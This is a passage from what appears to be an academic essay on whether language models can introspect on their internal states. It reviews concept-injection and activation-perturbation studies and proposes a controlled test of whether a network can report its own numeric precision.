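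Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore require *privileged access*. A system has it if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. In practice, the system must at least be more reliable than another model given the same visible output.

They also suggest that one might want to exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron. This may be sensible for finding out whether an AI system's testimony is useful. For the present question it would be a mistake, because grain is about as low-level as a property of a network can be, and excluding it would settle the question by definition.

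The choice of comparison model also matters. Binder and colleagues (2024) started this line of work by training models to predict their own behaviour, and found that they predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts did. But a model may predict another badly simply because the two are very different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore included nearly identical models, some of which differed only in the random values that training started from.

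"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 public models on grammar and word prediction. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured which one a model gave the higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If a model answered by inspecting its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a nearly identical model's probabilities, but they did not. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, but their answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities (0.25 at most). The models seem to use partly different information to produce sentences and to judge them.

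### Injected concepts

Researchers can prevent a model from relying on its training text by changing its internal state at random, so that no text could contain the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this at Anthropic with the company's Claude models from 2025 and earlier. He recorded a model's activations for a word such as "constellations" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern specific to that word. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected one.

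At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. To count as a success, the model had to say that it detected a thought before it mentioned the word, and it had to name the right concept. The required order rules out cases where the model reads the word in its own output and then reports it. None of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

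Lindsey lists four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its state has to be accurate, it has to depend causally on that state, and this influence must not go through the model's visible output. The model also has to represent the state *as* a state of its own; it is not enough for the state to cause the model to say "constellations". He says his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

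Later studies suggest that the effect is narrower than it first appeared. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two much larger sets of trials with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54 per cent of the trials with usable answers, but it named the right thought in at most 14 per cent at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Some injections also made it agree to absurd suggestions. At one of the better settings, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Because it reported injected thoughts more often than that, Lederman and Mahowald think it really can detect that something is unusual, but mostly without information about what it is.

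Even this much may be an artefact in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general shift in the model's output probabilities explained all its apparent success on yes-or-no questions.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight public models with up to 15 billion weights could detect changes to their own activations. He altered the activations in several ways, such as scaling them or adding noise, and included sham trials in which he changed nothing. In random pairs of one altered and one unaltered trial, the models gave the altered trial the higher score 50.07 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, and perfect detection 100 per cent.

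Again the activations contained the information. In the two models that Ferrara tested most thoroughly, a simple classifier detected the changes from the activations with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy. A specially trained version of one of them correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered trials. Without that training, the same model always gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question, but it expressed less confidence when Ferrara had altered its activations. Recording only the answer would not have revealed this difference. Ferrara did not run all his controls in full, and his models were much smaller than Lindsey's, so his results don't contradict Lindsey's. A forum post, *Introspection via localization*, reports that even very small models can identify *where* in their activations someone has made a change.

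These experiments probably reveal little about grain. An injected concept stands out from what the network normally computes. Rounding doesn't stand out in the same way, because a network that runs at 4 bits also uses 4-bit weights for any comparison it makes. Training at higher precision could have given the network a standard of what is normal, but the results of Izawa and colleagues show no sign of this. Also, a model that correctly reports "constellations" has reported a content, just as a person who says she is thinking of Orion has reported what she is thinking about and nothing about her neurons.

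### Reportable contents and the states that carry them

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic also studied which of a model's internal representations it could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how strongly a pattern of activations affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers call the set of patterns that the lens picks out the *J-space*. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

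In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

The lens separates representations that a model can report from those it can't. This resembles Metzinger's constraint of global availability, which requires that a person can use a conscious content for attention, thought and the control of action. Separating representations by whether the model can report them is different from separating a representation's content from its vehicle. A reportable representation has a grain like any other, but the lens selects patterns by what they lead the model to say. Finding "France" in the J-space therefore shows that the model can talk about France, but not that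 it can say how many units carry the concept or how coarsely the computer rounds their values.

The J-space fits the idea that networks have access to contents and not to grain, but it is not evidence that networks lack access to grain. Researchers could use the lens to look for such evidence by running a model at 4 bits, asking about its format and checking whether any pattern that would lead it to output "4-bit" becomes stronger. This might reveal information that the model has but does not include in its answer, as seems to happen with letter counts.

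### A test of access to rounding

A better test of access to grain would combine the controls from these studies and round the activations as well as the weights. Suppose engineers run one network at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with 100 trials per format in random order. In each trial, the network writes a short paragraph on an everyday subject and then has to say which of the three formats it is running in. The options appear in a different order each time, and the prompt contains no worked examples.

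If the answers have nothing to do with the format, the expected score is 300/3 = 100 correct, with a standard deviation of

√(300 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 8.2.

A reasonable pass mark is 125 correct answers, or about 42 per cent, which is three standard deviations above chance. A network that was guessing would reach it less than twice in a thousand attempts. A network that identifies its format half the time would almost always pass. One with a true accuracy of 40 per cent would pass only about 30 per cent of the time, so the test could easily miss weak access.

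However, this calculation treats the 300 answers as independent guesses, and they may not be. Rounding could change the network's favourite answer for reasons unrelated to its format. In the extreme case, each version gives the same arbitrary answer every time. Of the 27 possible combinations of answers, one is right for all three versions and six are right for exactly two, so the network scores 200 or 300 in 7 cases out of 27, or 26 per cent. The odd behaviour of Qwen3-8B at 4 bits suggests that this is a realistic worry. Testing several unrelated networks would reduce the risk, since three would all pass by this kind of accident less than 2 per cent of the time.

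The test also needs the following controls:

- *An outside reader.* A separate 16-bit copy reads each paragraph and guesses the format of the network that wrote it. The network should beat this copy by at least 25 correct answers, which is about two standard deviations of the difference between their scores.
- *Swapped paragraphs.* In extra trials, each version answers after a paragraph that another version wrote. If its answer goes with the paragraph, it is relying on visible text.
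- *Identical copies.* As in the control that Izawa and colleagues used, three 16-bit copies take the test under different labels. They should score about 100, and a higher score would mean that the set-up gives away the answer.
- *Equal damage.* Ferrara compares his interventions with random ones that disturb the model equally. Here, engineers would add enough random noise to the 16-bit version to make it perform as badly as the 4-bit version on ordinary tasks. If the network calls this version "4-bit", it is detecting damage and not rounding.
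- *New rounding methods.* If the network has had any training on the question, the test should use methods that were not part of that training.

The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 100, and a classifier also fails on the activations | Rounding leaves little trace that anyone could use |
| About 100, but a classifier succeeds | The information is decodable but does not reach the answer |
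| 125 or more, but no better than the outside reader | The network infers its format from its own text |
| 125 or more and better than the reader, but fails the equal-damage control | The network detects that something is wrong |
| 125 or more, and passes every control | The network can output information about its own grain |

Izawa and colleagues' findings on weights suggest that the second result is the most likely for ordinary public models. That result would not rule out access at the level of use, since the network could take its rounding into account elsewhere without being able to report it.

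### What a low score would leave open

A low score would show that the network cannot report its grain, but not that anything seems smooth to it, or even that it would *say* so. The network has to pick one of three options, all of which assume that it has a format with a certain number of bits. If it could answer freely about the parts of its states, it might respond like any of the three versions of the colour program: with no answer, "I cannot tell" or "It has no parts", and only the last resembles an appearance of smoothness.

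A follow-up question would therefore have to allow those answers and ask about a simple state. Researchers could show a plain pink square to a network that handles both images and text, and ask whether its representation of the pink has separate parts, with "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" as possible answers. This test would probably fail with current language models, because they have learned from their training text that computers store everything as separate numbers. A model could answer "yes" from this general knowledge, as a person could from a textbook.

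It would be better to train a small network on no text about computers. It could learn from pictures to answer "has parts" for woven cloth, "no parts" for sheets of plastic and "cannot tell" for photographs too blurred to tell the two apart. The researchers would then ask it whether the pink has parts, a question it was not trained on. If it answered "no parts", they could give it accurate, usable information about the steps in its own colour states and ask again. If the unrepresented-grain reading is right, the answer should change to "has parts" or "cannot tell", while an equally long but irrelevant signal should make no difference.

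The network might take the question to be about the square, which is plain. In that case, information about its own states should not affect the answer, so a change in the answer would be more informative than the first answer. But if nothing changed, the researchers could not be sure whether the reading was wrong or the network had been describing the square all along. People have much the same problem when they try to attend to their experience of a pink wall and end up attending to the wall.
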